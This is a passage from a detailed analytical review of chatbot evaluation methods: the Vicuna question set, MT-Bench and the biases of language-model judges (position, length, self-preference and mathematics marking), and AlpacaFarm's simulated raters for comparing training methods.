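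The researchers trained their chat models, called Guanaco, on about 9,000 examples from OASST1, a collection of crowdsourced conversations. OASST1's rules forbade contributors to use GPT models, so Guanaco, unlike Vicuna, did not learn by copying ChatGPT.

GPT-4 scored each model's answers alongside ChatGPT's, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers reported the result as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. Comparing every model with ChatGPT avoids producing several totals for the same model.

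| Model | ChatGPT's answer first | ChatGPT's answer second | Mean | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-65B | 96.7% | 101.9% | 99.3% | ±4.4 |
| Guanaco-33B | 96.5% | 99.2% | 97.8% | ±4.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 91.2% | 98.7% | 94.9% | ±4.5 |
| Bard | 93.2% | 96.4% | 94.8% | ±4.1 |
| Guanaco-7B | 84.1% | 89.8% | 87.0% | ±5.4 |
| Alpaca-13B | 63.8% | 76.7% | 69.4% | ±4.2 |

Guanaco-65B was slightly worse than ChatGPT in one order and slightly better in the other. Its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 95% to 104%, and Vicuna's from 90% to 99%, so the set gives only weak evidence that Guanaco was better than Vicuna. Dettmers and colleagues blamed the wide margins on the marking scale, because it is unclear whether an 8 out of 10 means the same thing on different questions. They recommended asking the judge to pick a winner instead.

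Alpaca's marks support that advice. Swapping the order of the answers moved its percentage by 13 points, more than Guanaco's or Vicuna's. But when Wang and colleagues counted only who won, Vicuna beat Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions in either order.

### Training data mattered more than size

Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on eight data sets and found that the choice of data could change a model's score on Vicuna's 80 questions far more than its score on MMLU. The 65-billion-parameter model got its best MMLU score, 63.9, after training on FLAN v2, a large collection of standard research tasks, but it got only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's questions. Guanaco-65B, another of the fine-tuned models, scored 62.2 on MMLU and got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's questions.

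Even Guanaco-7B scored 87.0%, far above the 70.7% scored by a 65-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's data. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more or reasoned better. The researchers suspected that a model's score on either test depends largely on how closely its fine-tuning data resembles the test. They found none of Vicuna's questions in Guanaco's training data, so the resemblance must be in the kind of request and answer.

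The question set did little to reveal Guanaco's weakness in mathematics, because only three of its 80 questions were mathematics problems and a model could fail all three and lose very little of its total score. When the researchers asked Guanaco-65B to factorise 1833, it called the number prime and then listed factors, all but one of them wrong. The researchers' own correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, since that makes 2,193. The correct factorisation is 3 × 13 × 47.

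### People and GPT-4 rank the models

Dettmers and colleagues also ran a tournament among eight models on the 80 questions, once with paid crowdworkers as judges and once with GPT-4. They used the results to compute Elo ratings, a method from chess that Chatbot Arena also used at first.

| Model | Rank by human raters | Rank by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 |
| Guanaco-65B | 2 | 2 |
| Guanaco-7B | 3 | 8 |
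| Guanaco-33B | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5 | 4 |
| Guanaco-13B | 6 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 5 |
| Bard | 8 | 7 |

The reported Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.55. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.43. The ranks in the table give a Spearman correlation of 0.62, and leaving out Guanaco-7B raises it to 0.96. With so few models, disagreement over a single one can determine whether the judge appears mediocre or excellent.

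GPT-4 may well have been right about Guanaco-7B. The human raters ranked this small model above two of its three larger versions, and ranked ChatGPT seventh out of eight. The raters agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.42), and GPT-4 agreed even less with their majority on individual comparisons (0.25). When the researchers compared answers by ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B, they often disagreed about which was better.

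The choice of questions also affected ChatGPT's position. GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT fifth on Vicuna's 80 questions but second, just ahead of Guanaco-65B, on 953 user messages from OASST1. Those messages came from the same project as Guanaco's training data, so they should have favoured Guanaco, if anything. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that Vicuna's questions favour open models. They report the 99.3% figure in their summary and, a few sentences later, call the chatbot benchmarks of the time "not trustworthy" for measuring chatbot performance.

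### What the set was good for

The 80 questions were cheap to use. Wang and colleagues put the cost of comparing two models at $2 with GPT-4 as the judge and $30 with one human judge paid roughly the US minimum wage. Anyone could download the questions and repeat the test on a new model the same day, which no group could do with a panel of human raters.

The eighty questions also got the large differences right. They ranked LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGPT from worst to best in that order, and thousands of human votes soon produced the same ranking. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) rated them 826, 930, 1061 and 1130, with ChatGPT listed as GPT-3.5. For a few dollars, a researcher could have checked whether a new data set was a clear improvement on Alpaca's.

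The sizes of the gaps were less reliable. Vicuna's lead over Alpaca in the Arena ratings implies that voters would choose Vicuna about 68% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it at least 90% of the time. The figures needn't match, because voters used their own prompts, but GPT-4's instructions also listed "level of details" among the criteria, which put Alpaca's short answers at a particular disadvantage. ChatGPT's lead over Vicuna implies that voters would choose it about 60% of the time, close to the 55% of questions on which GPT-4 preferred it.

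On harder questions, the open models did not come as close to ChatGPT as the earlier percentages suggested. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded each answer separately, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, Guanaco-65B 6.41 and a later Vicuna-13B, trained on more conversations, 6.39. Both open models therefore got about 80% of GPT-3.5's score, although this percentage is no easier to interpret than those from the old test.

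When LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023, it noted that its GPT-4 pipeline offered no scalable way to add new models to a ranking. That summer it archived the old questions and code. In the notes to *vicuna-blog-eval* (2023), LMSYS advises researchers to use the newer question set, because the old questions are "relatively easy" and the method does not address position bias. The percentages have stayed in use longer. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) still cites Guanaco's 99.3% as evidence of QLoRA's efficiency, without the margin of error.

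## MT-Bench: eighty two-turn questions and a study of the judge

In June 2023 LMSYS replaced Vicuna's questions with MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder questions, each with a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues published it with a study of language models as judges. They tested GPT-4 and two other models for four kinds of judging error, tried some remedies, and compared the models' verdicts with about 3,000 votes from human experts. Their main result was that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, and this became the usual argument for using a model as the judge.

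### Eight categories and a second turn

LMSYS chose the eight categories by looking through two months of prompts from Chatbot Arena's users. The categories are writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The researchers wrote ten questions for each category by hand, whereas GPT-4 had written the questions in Vicuna's set. Mathematics and coding make up 20 of the 80 questions, twice as many as in Vicuna's set.

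MT-Bench keeps the travel post about Hawaii but adds a follow-up: "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." One of the mathematics questions defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x such that f(x) = 0. Since f(2) is 0, a model that answers the first part correctly can reuse x = 2 as the answer to the second.

In the standard version, GPT-4 reads one model's conversation, writes a short explanation and rates each turn from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the mean of its 160 ratings. Vicuna's total had varied with the opponent it was scored alongside, and rating one conversation at a time avoids that problem.

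The follow-up makes judging harder because it often refers back to the first answer. One question asks for five works of art and a way to turn each into an interactive experience for children, and its follow-up asks for a concrete plan for "your second example". One model had listed Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory* second and the other the *Mona Lisa*, so each wrote a plan for a different work. When Zheng and colleagues split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 took the *Mona Lisa* to be the second example for both models and ruled against the Dalí plan as less relevant. They therefore gave the judge both full conversations and told it to focus on the second question, which greatly reduced such mistakes.

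The second turn also separates models that look alike on the first:

| Model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 |
| Claude-v1 | 8.15 | 7.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.08 | 7.81 |
| WizardLM-13B | 7.12 | 5.59 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.81 | 5.96 |

WizardLM-13B scores higher than Vicuna-13B on the first turn but lower on the second. Their training data may explain this, since WizardLM was trained on single requests generated with Evol-Instruct and Vicuna on whole conversations.

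The follow-up is the same whatever the model wrote, so MT-Bench can't show whether a model asks a useful question or recovers after a user objects. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of test static and consider two turns and 80 conversations too few. Several successors are larger. MT-Bench++ extends the conversations to eight turns, and MT-Bench-101 has 1,388 conversations sorted by the skill they test. MT-Eval compares the same models in single-turn and multi-turn settings, and most do considerably worse in multi-turn settings.

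### Position bias

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, with enough randomness that the two answers differed a little. Each judge then compared the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
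| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining few per cent were replies in the wrong format. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first on three quarters of the questions. Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so the label "Assistant A" partly caused this bias.

Reading the judge's explanations would not have exposed its position bias. On a question about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's answer higher than Vicuna's when GPT-3.5's came first, and its explanation described that answer as more detailed and covering a wider range of topics. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer higher and gave the same reasons.

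This test was deliberately hard, since even a person might struggle to choose between two answers by the same model. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with other models, its verdict stayed the same in 67.5% of cases against Claude-v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against LLaMA-13B. Consistency also depended on the subject, at 86% in mathematics and coding but only 36% in the humanities. Position bias is therefore worst where researchers most need the judge, when two models are about equally good and the question has no right answer.

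To counter position bias, Zheng and colleagues mainly asked the judge to compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. They counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. With many prompts, randomizing the order is also enough, because the bias then helps both models about equally.

The researchers also tried few-shot judging, which puts worked examples in the judge's prompt. Three examples, one for each possible verdict, raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they made each call four times as expensive and hardly changed GPT-4's agreement with people. With the examples, GPT-3.5's bias shifted from the first answer to the second. Training Vicuna-13B, a weaker judge, on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena produced a larger gain, raising its consistency from about 15% to 65.0%.

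Newer judges do better on ordinary MT-Bench comparisons. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on answer pairs that human experts had voted on in 2023. Among the 16 judges whose consistency they measured, the median judge changed its verdict on about 9% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, found higher rates of 18% to 23% with four judges and 480 pairs of answers from a wider range of models. Neither result is comparable with GPT-4's 65% consistency, because most of these pairs came from two different models.

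In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) reports results on 400 real MT-Bench pairs. When a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie, GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 12 to 54. Most of the added ties must be pairs on which the order had decided the winner. Soumik calls position bias negligible in five judges from 2024 and 2025, but measured it on pairs of identical answers, a test that the judges of 2023 also passed by declaring ties.

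The bias can still be severe on other material. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose between summaries with no option to call a tie, and swapping the order changed 24% to 53% of the verdicts. The bias doesn't always favour the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 of them, and the one shown first on only one. Norman and colleagues had found only a slight position bias in the same model on MT-Bench pairs, so a judge's bias can evidently vary with the kind of answer it compares.

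Swapping is still a sensible precaution, but it requires a second call and can lower accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks more attractive, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. The judge was often right in one order and wrong in the other, and the rule turned those verdicts into ties.

### Length bias

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten that made each point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original.

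GPT-4 failed on two of the 23 answers (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 (91.3%). One padded answer listed the two steps cells use to make proteins (transcription and translation) twice, and Claude-v1 praised it as the "more in-depth and detailed explanation".

The test used a crude kind of padding, so GPT-4 could pass it and still favor an answer that is merely wordy. The pairwise prompt already included an instruction to ignore length, and Zheng and colleagues proposed no further remedy. AlpacaEval's developers later used a regression to correct for length.

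Evidence on length bias in recent judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in answer length with the verdict, found almost no relationship for any of their 21 judges, and concluded that length bias had shrunk greatly. This result is hard to interpret because Alpaca's answers in this data were both short and weak, so even a fair judge should show some preference for longer answers.

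Tests that hold the content fixed are more informative. Soumik had a model pad 50 short answers without adding facts. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. So length bias depends on the judge, and at least one judge chooses shorter answers slightly more often. When Ma and colleagues lengthened one answer in each MT-Bench pair, 25% to 28% of verdicts changed, although some would probably have changed on a rerun.

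Soumik also tested formatting, which the 2023 study had not. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. There were only two readers, but the gap is large. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose the formatted version 53% of the time, close to the human rate. A model that learns to format its answers could score better against a rival without giving better information.

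### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues tested for self-preference by comparing each judge's win rates for six models with those from human experts. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the experts gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

They considered this inconclusive because the judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited and the differences small. A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good, or because it favours a style that other models share. The ideal experiment would be to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, but they saw no easy way to do that and proposed no remedy.

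*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models as "gold" judges to account for answer quality. It counts a judge as biased only to the extent that the judge rates its own answers higher than the gold judges do. This measure is only as reliable as the gold judges' ratings, and the gold judges may favor the same kinds of answers as the judge being tested.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer MT-Bench and then judge all the answers, including their own. Qwen 2.5 7B, by far the weakest, ranked itself joint first, while the average of all five judges put it last. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also ranked themselves first. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked Gemini first, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked itself fourth, so not every judge favours itself enough to change the ranking.

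### Marking mathematics

As a judge, GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. In one, a customer buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The total is $280, but one model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second model right. When given the problem alone, it answered $280.

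Zheng and colleagues tested how often GPT-4 accepts wrong answers to the ten mathematics questions. It judged answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. When told to solve each problem itself before judging, it failed in six. Some failures remained because the models' answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 sometimes copied their mistakes into its own working.

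Reference-guided judging, in which GPT-4 solves the problem separately and uses its solution as the reference, worked better, with three failures in 20. The method can only help with problems the judge solves correctly on its own.

Judges have since become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Norman and colleagues also tested their judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 96%. The same two judges agreed with MT-Bench's human votes 83% and 85% of the time. Agreement with those votes is therefore very weak evidence of whether a judge can recognise a correct answer.

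### What the 85% leaves out

The human votes came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged at least 20 questions. They compared answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 agreed with an expert on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and two experts agreed with each other on 81%.

These percentages include only comparisons on which both raters picked a winner. They leave out every tie, and every case in which the judge changed its mind after a swap. Counting those cases as ties gives much lower figures:

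| Rater compared with a human expert, first turn | All verdicts | Only where both picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing pairs | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| GPT-4, scoring one answer at a time | 60% of 1,280 | 85% of 739 |
| Claude-v1, comparing pairs | 54% of 1,341 | 85% of 648 |
| Another human expert | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The last column can be misleading. Claude-v1 also reaches 85% there, although it had by far the worst position bias of the three judges, because the calculation discards more than half of its comparisons. When those comparisons are included, Claude-v1 falls 12 points behind GPT-4.

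GPT-4 can agree with experts more often (85%) than experts agree with each other (81%) without being a better judge than a person. Suppose three experts vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts. Individual experts' unusual votes lower the agreement between experts more than their agreement with the judge, because either expert in a pair can cast one.

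A fairer test compares both GPT-4 and the individual experts with the expert majority. Where both sides picked a winner, a single expert matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 85%. With all verdicts included, the figures were 81% and 67%. GPT-4 no longer comes out ahead in this comparison, though the experts have an advantage because each one's vote counts towards the majority.

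Some disagreements were matters of opinion. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or been persuaded by a fluent explanation. Both of GPT-4's verdicts on Japanese etiquette, for example, would have sounded convincing.

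These numbers have barely changed in three years, even though models have improved. Norman and colleagues report agreement of 79% to 85% when the human verdict was not a tie, but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because correcting 85% for a choice between two options gives a kappa of 0.70. The kappas probably include the ties that the percentages leave out. With three equally likely outcomes, a kappa of 0.48 means raw agreement of about 65%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023.

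Soumik, who counted ties, found agreement of 58% to 66% with a simple prompt. Combining swapped answers, step-by-step reasoning and a list of criteria raised agreement to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best result, but barely changed it for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement is limited partly because the human labels were ties on 24% of the pairs, while four of the five judges called a tie on only 3% or 4% with the simple prompt. The experts also often disagreed with one another, so no judge can match them all.

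### Why agreement is lowest for close models

Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Zheng and colleagues calculated it for each pair of models and found that it rose from about 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones.

Much of this rise would occur even if the raters could not judge individual answers at all. Suppose two raters each pick the stronger model's answer with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both pick the stronger model or both pick the weaker one, so

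agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Suppose two raters each independently prefer model A to model B with probability *p*. If the models are equal, *p* is 0.5 and the raters agree 50% of the time. If A is so much better that *p* is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time, although neither has noticed anything except which model is generally better. Zheng and colleagues' six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so easy pairs must have raised the average agreement.

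For a researcher comparing two versions of the same model, 70% is the more relevant figure. Imagine that people prefer version A on 55% of prompts, and that the judge picks the answer people prefer 70% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. The judge will then pick A on

0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52

or 52% of prompts. A ten-point lead has shrunk to four. About 400 prompts are enough to distinguish 55% from an even split, but distinguishing 52% takes about 2,500, and MT-Bench has 80. If the errors favour one version, say because it writes longer answers, the judge may even pick the wrong winner.

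### Scores near the ceiling

In June 2023, LMSYS listed MT-Bench scores for 31 models, ranging from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4. For the 20 models that also had a Chatbot Arena rating, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Despite this wide range of scores, MT-Bench could not reliably order close rivals. GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and a smaller Claude model scored 7.94, 7.90 and 7.85, but Arena voters ranked both Claude models above GPT-3.5.

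The scores that Zhu and colleagues collected show what has happened since. Each column gives one judge's marks:

| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
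| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

The three strongest models average 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61 across the five judges. Changing the judge moves a model's score by far more than the gaps between these averages, and Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude each come first under at least one judge. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sampled from their data, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did 51% of the time, even with five answers per question. Rotating through the five judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls.

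*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum. MT-Bench nearly fits this definition when Gemini is the judge, since the three leading models all score above 9.6 out of 10. Its scores still separate them from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, unless Qwen is the judge.

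## AlpacaFarm: ranking training methods on 805 instructions

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 picks the same answers as people, but a researcher choosing between two training methods needs to know whether the method that wins when a language model does all the rating would also win with human raters. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training models with several methods, once on preferences from language models and once on preferences from people, and comparing the two rankings. AlpacaEval later reused the 805 instructions from this comparison.

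A group that included Alpaca's developers published AlpacaFarm in May 2023. Fine-tuning on examples had become cheap by then, but preference optimisation was still hard to study. Collecting human comparisons could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, and few groups had published code they had shown to work. Some researchers also questioned whether reinforcement learning was worth the effort. Text-davinci-003 was the only model in its series that OpenAI had trained with PPO, and the model before it already worked very well.

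### Where the instructions come from

The 805 instructions combine five existing test sets:

| Test set | Instructions | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | The researchers |
| Open Assistant | 188 | Contributors to a crowdsourcing project |
| Koala | 156 | Users who posted their queries online |
| Anthropic's helpfulness set | 129 | Crowdworkers talking to a chat model |
| Vicuna | 80 | GPT-4 |

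Typical requests are to discuss the causes of the Great Depression, to help the user write more neatly, and to turn a Martin Luther King speech into a rap song. More than half of the tasks are requests for information, according to *WildBench* (2024), a later benchmark built from real users' queries.

The set contains few instructions whose answers are hard to judge, partly by design. *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) started from real queries but removed all programming and non-English queries, because its crowdworkers could not review the answers reliably.

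Dubois and colleagues chose this mixture to resemble what people had typed into Alpaca's public demo, which collected about 300,000 queries in the week of 13 March 2023. The terms of use did not allow the group to publish these queries. The researchers picked 200 of them by hand that contained no personal details, unsafe requests or questions about the chatbot itself, and measured the win rates of 11 systems on these 200 queries and on the 805 instructions. The two sets of win rates had an r² of 0.97, meaning that a linear fit to one set accounts for 97% of the variation in the other.

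This is good evidence that the 805 instructions can stand in for simple demo queries. But the systems ranged from base LLaMA, with a win rate of 11%, to GPT-4, with 79%, and most sensible sets of prompts would have spread them similarly. The same simulated raters judged both sets, so a bias in the raters would have affected both and left the correlation high.

### Thirteen simulated raters

Dubois and colleagues replaced human raters with 13 judges, of which five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. Their prompts differ in the worked examples, the output format and the number of comparisons per call. One GPT-4 prompt includes an instruction to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. The program varies which judge it uses and puts the two answers in random order. It also samples the judge's reply with a good deal of randomness, so the same judge can give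 different verdicts on the same pair.

The variety is there because human raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. For training labels, but not evaluation labels, the program also replaces half of the verdicts with coin tosses, which halves the number of calls to the judges. A coin toss gives the wrong result half the time, so this flips 25% of the verdicts.

Without the flips, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of comparisons, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66%. Random guessing would score 50%, so neither the simulated raters nor the crowdworkers predicted other people's choices very well. Agreement was also far below the 80% or more that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench. One reason is that the AlpacaFarm raters could not call a tie, even when two answers differed only in punctuation. In about 18%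 of the human verdicts, one answer was rated only "slightly better".

The simulated raters were much cheaper. A thousand comparisons cost $300 with crowdworkers, $12 with the 13 judges, and $6 with the version that tosses a coin half the time. For the full experiment, the human training labels cost $3,000, and evaluating each model on the 805 instructions cost another $242. According to the post announcing AlpacaFarm, a complete simulated run takes less than a day and costs under $200, including GPU rental.

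### Training each method on both kinds of label

The experiment used the 52,000 Alpaca examples and one base model, LLaMA-7B:

1. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 of the examples. This model, SFT 10k, was the starting point for every method.
2. SFT 10k wrote two answers to each of 10,000 other instructions.
3. The simulated raters chose the better answer in each pair. Separately, crowdworkers did the same.
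4. The researchers trained models by each method on the simulated labels, and by some of the methods on the human labels.
5. Each model answered the 805 instructions, with text-davinci-003 as the baseline. Simulated raters judged the models trained on simulated labels, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human labels.

PPO and several other methods use a reward model, which is trained on the labels to score answers. Best-of-*n* leaves the chat model unchanged, has it write *n* answers to each prompt, and returns the one with the highest score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the chat model on answers picked this way. Binary FeedME fine-tunes on the preferred answer from each pair, without a reward model.

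| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k (all the Alpaca data, no preferences) | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Text-davinci-001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
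| LLaMA-7B, base model | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.98. This result became the main evidence that a cheap simulation can replace human ratings when researchers develop training methods.

Ten systems have a figure in both columns, and their two orders differ only by two swaps of neighbours, which gives

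ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (10 × 99) = 0.976

Dubois and colleagues did not train four of the ten models, including GPT-4 and base LLaMA, whose places were predictable. When they left these four out, the correlation was 0.94. That figure is based on six models, two of which had no preference training. The other four (PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME) are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

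The researchers did not have human raters evaluate two further methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, because both did worse than the starting model in the simulation. The correlation therefore could not show whether the simulation had wrongly rejected a good method.

The best-supported result is PPO's improvement over its starting model, which was 10.1 points in the simulation and 10.8 points with human raters, several times the standard error in both cases. The simulation was too imprecise to resolve smaller differences. PPO led best-of-1024 by 1.8 points in the simulation, about one standard error of either method's score, but by 4.4 points with human raters.

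PPO and DPO tied at 46.8%. DPO had no human result, and the October 2023 slides by Dubois and colleagues list the other six methods without it. The tie weakens their suggestion that a reward model may be important. They based it on binary FeedME and binary reward conditioning, which learn directly from the pairs and brought no improvement. DPO also learns directly from the pairs, but it did as well as PPO. Later papers used scores on the same 805 instructions to rank many variants of DPO, often with gaps of only a few points.

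### The two reversals

One of the swapped pairs is SFT 10k and SFT 52k. Crowdworkers preferred SFT 10k by 44.3% to 40.7%, and the simulated raters preferred SFT 52k by 39.2% to 36.7%. If the errors are independent, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.4 points, so chance could easily explain either gap. The extra 42,000 training examples probably made little difference.

The disagreement over the other pair, PPO and ChatGPT, is harder to dismiss. With human raters, PPO had a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% to 52.9%, while in the simulation ChatGPT led by 61.4% to 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues doubted the human result because nobody expected a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to be better than ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they averaged 333. The PPO model's answers were about twice as long, and the crowdworkers liked long answers.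 On AlpacaEval, which used a slightly different judge and no length limit, ChatGPT had a win rate of 89% and the PPO model 44%.

But the two PPO figures also come from different models, one trained on simulated labels and the other on human labels. When crowdworkers rated the best PPO model from the simulation, its win rate was only 43%, well below ChatGPT's 52.9%. With that model in place of the one trained on human labels, the human ranking would also have put ChatGPT first.

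The 43% human win rate is a more serious problem than either reversal, because SFT 10k, the model PPO started from, had a rate of 44%. The simulated raters scored the PPO model ten points above SFT 10k, but human raters saw no improvement. PPO did improve the model when the researchers ran it again on human labels, so the simulation correctly showed that PPO is a good method, even though it overrated the model trained in simulation.

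Dubois and colleagues claimed only the first of these. They intended users to develop a method cheaply in simulation, then collect human preferences and train the real model on those. Most people who have since used the 805 instructions skip the second step and report the judge's results for the finished model. The correlation of 0.98 is much weaker support for that use.

### Longer answers

Training on preferences made the answers longer. SFT 10k's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, best-of-16 answers averaged 565 characters, and PPO answers averaged 683 after 40 training steps. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, SFT 10k listed five words in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each cause.

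Many readers would prefer the second answer, and the raters tended to favor longer answers. When two answers differed in length, crowdworkers chose the longer one 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%. When only one answer contained a list, crowdworkers chose it 69% of the time and simulated raters 63%. *AlpacaFarm* takes this similarity as a sign that its simulation is realistic, which is fair for a simulator of crowdworkers. But because the crowdworkers had the same preferences, their ratings could not expose a method that improved its score mainly by writing more. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) makes the same point about language-model judges, which can agree because they favor the same surface features.

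Answer length only partly explained the win rates. Base LLaMA wrote the longest answers, at 950 characters, and almost always lost. SFT 10k wrote shorter answers than binary FeedME but had a higher human win rate. Still, among the methods trained on human preferences, best-of-*n* and PPO had the longest answers and the highest human win rates.

The added text was sometimes false. SFT 10k's answer to "Who made Berlin?" was that the German people had made it. The PPO model trained on simulated labels generated a long history in which two tribes settled the area around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". The answer from the PPO model trained on human labels described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues said they did not know how much of PPO's gain came from style and how much from better content.

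### A more accurate rater that gave worse advice

AlpacaFarm's rater combines 13 judges with random noise. AlpacaFarm added the noise because of over-optimisation, although a single GPT-4 prompt was more consistent and could match people better. One such prompt agreed with the human majority on 68% of comparisons.

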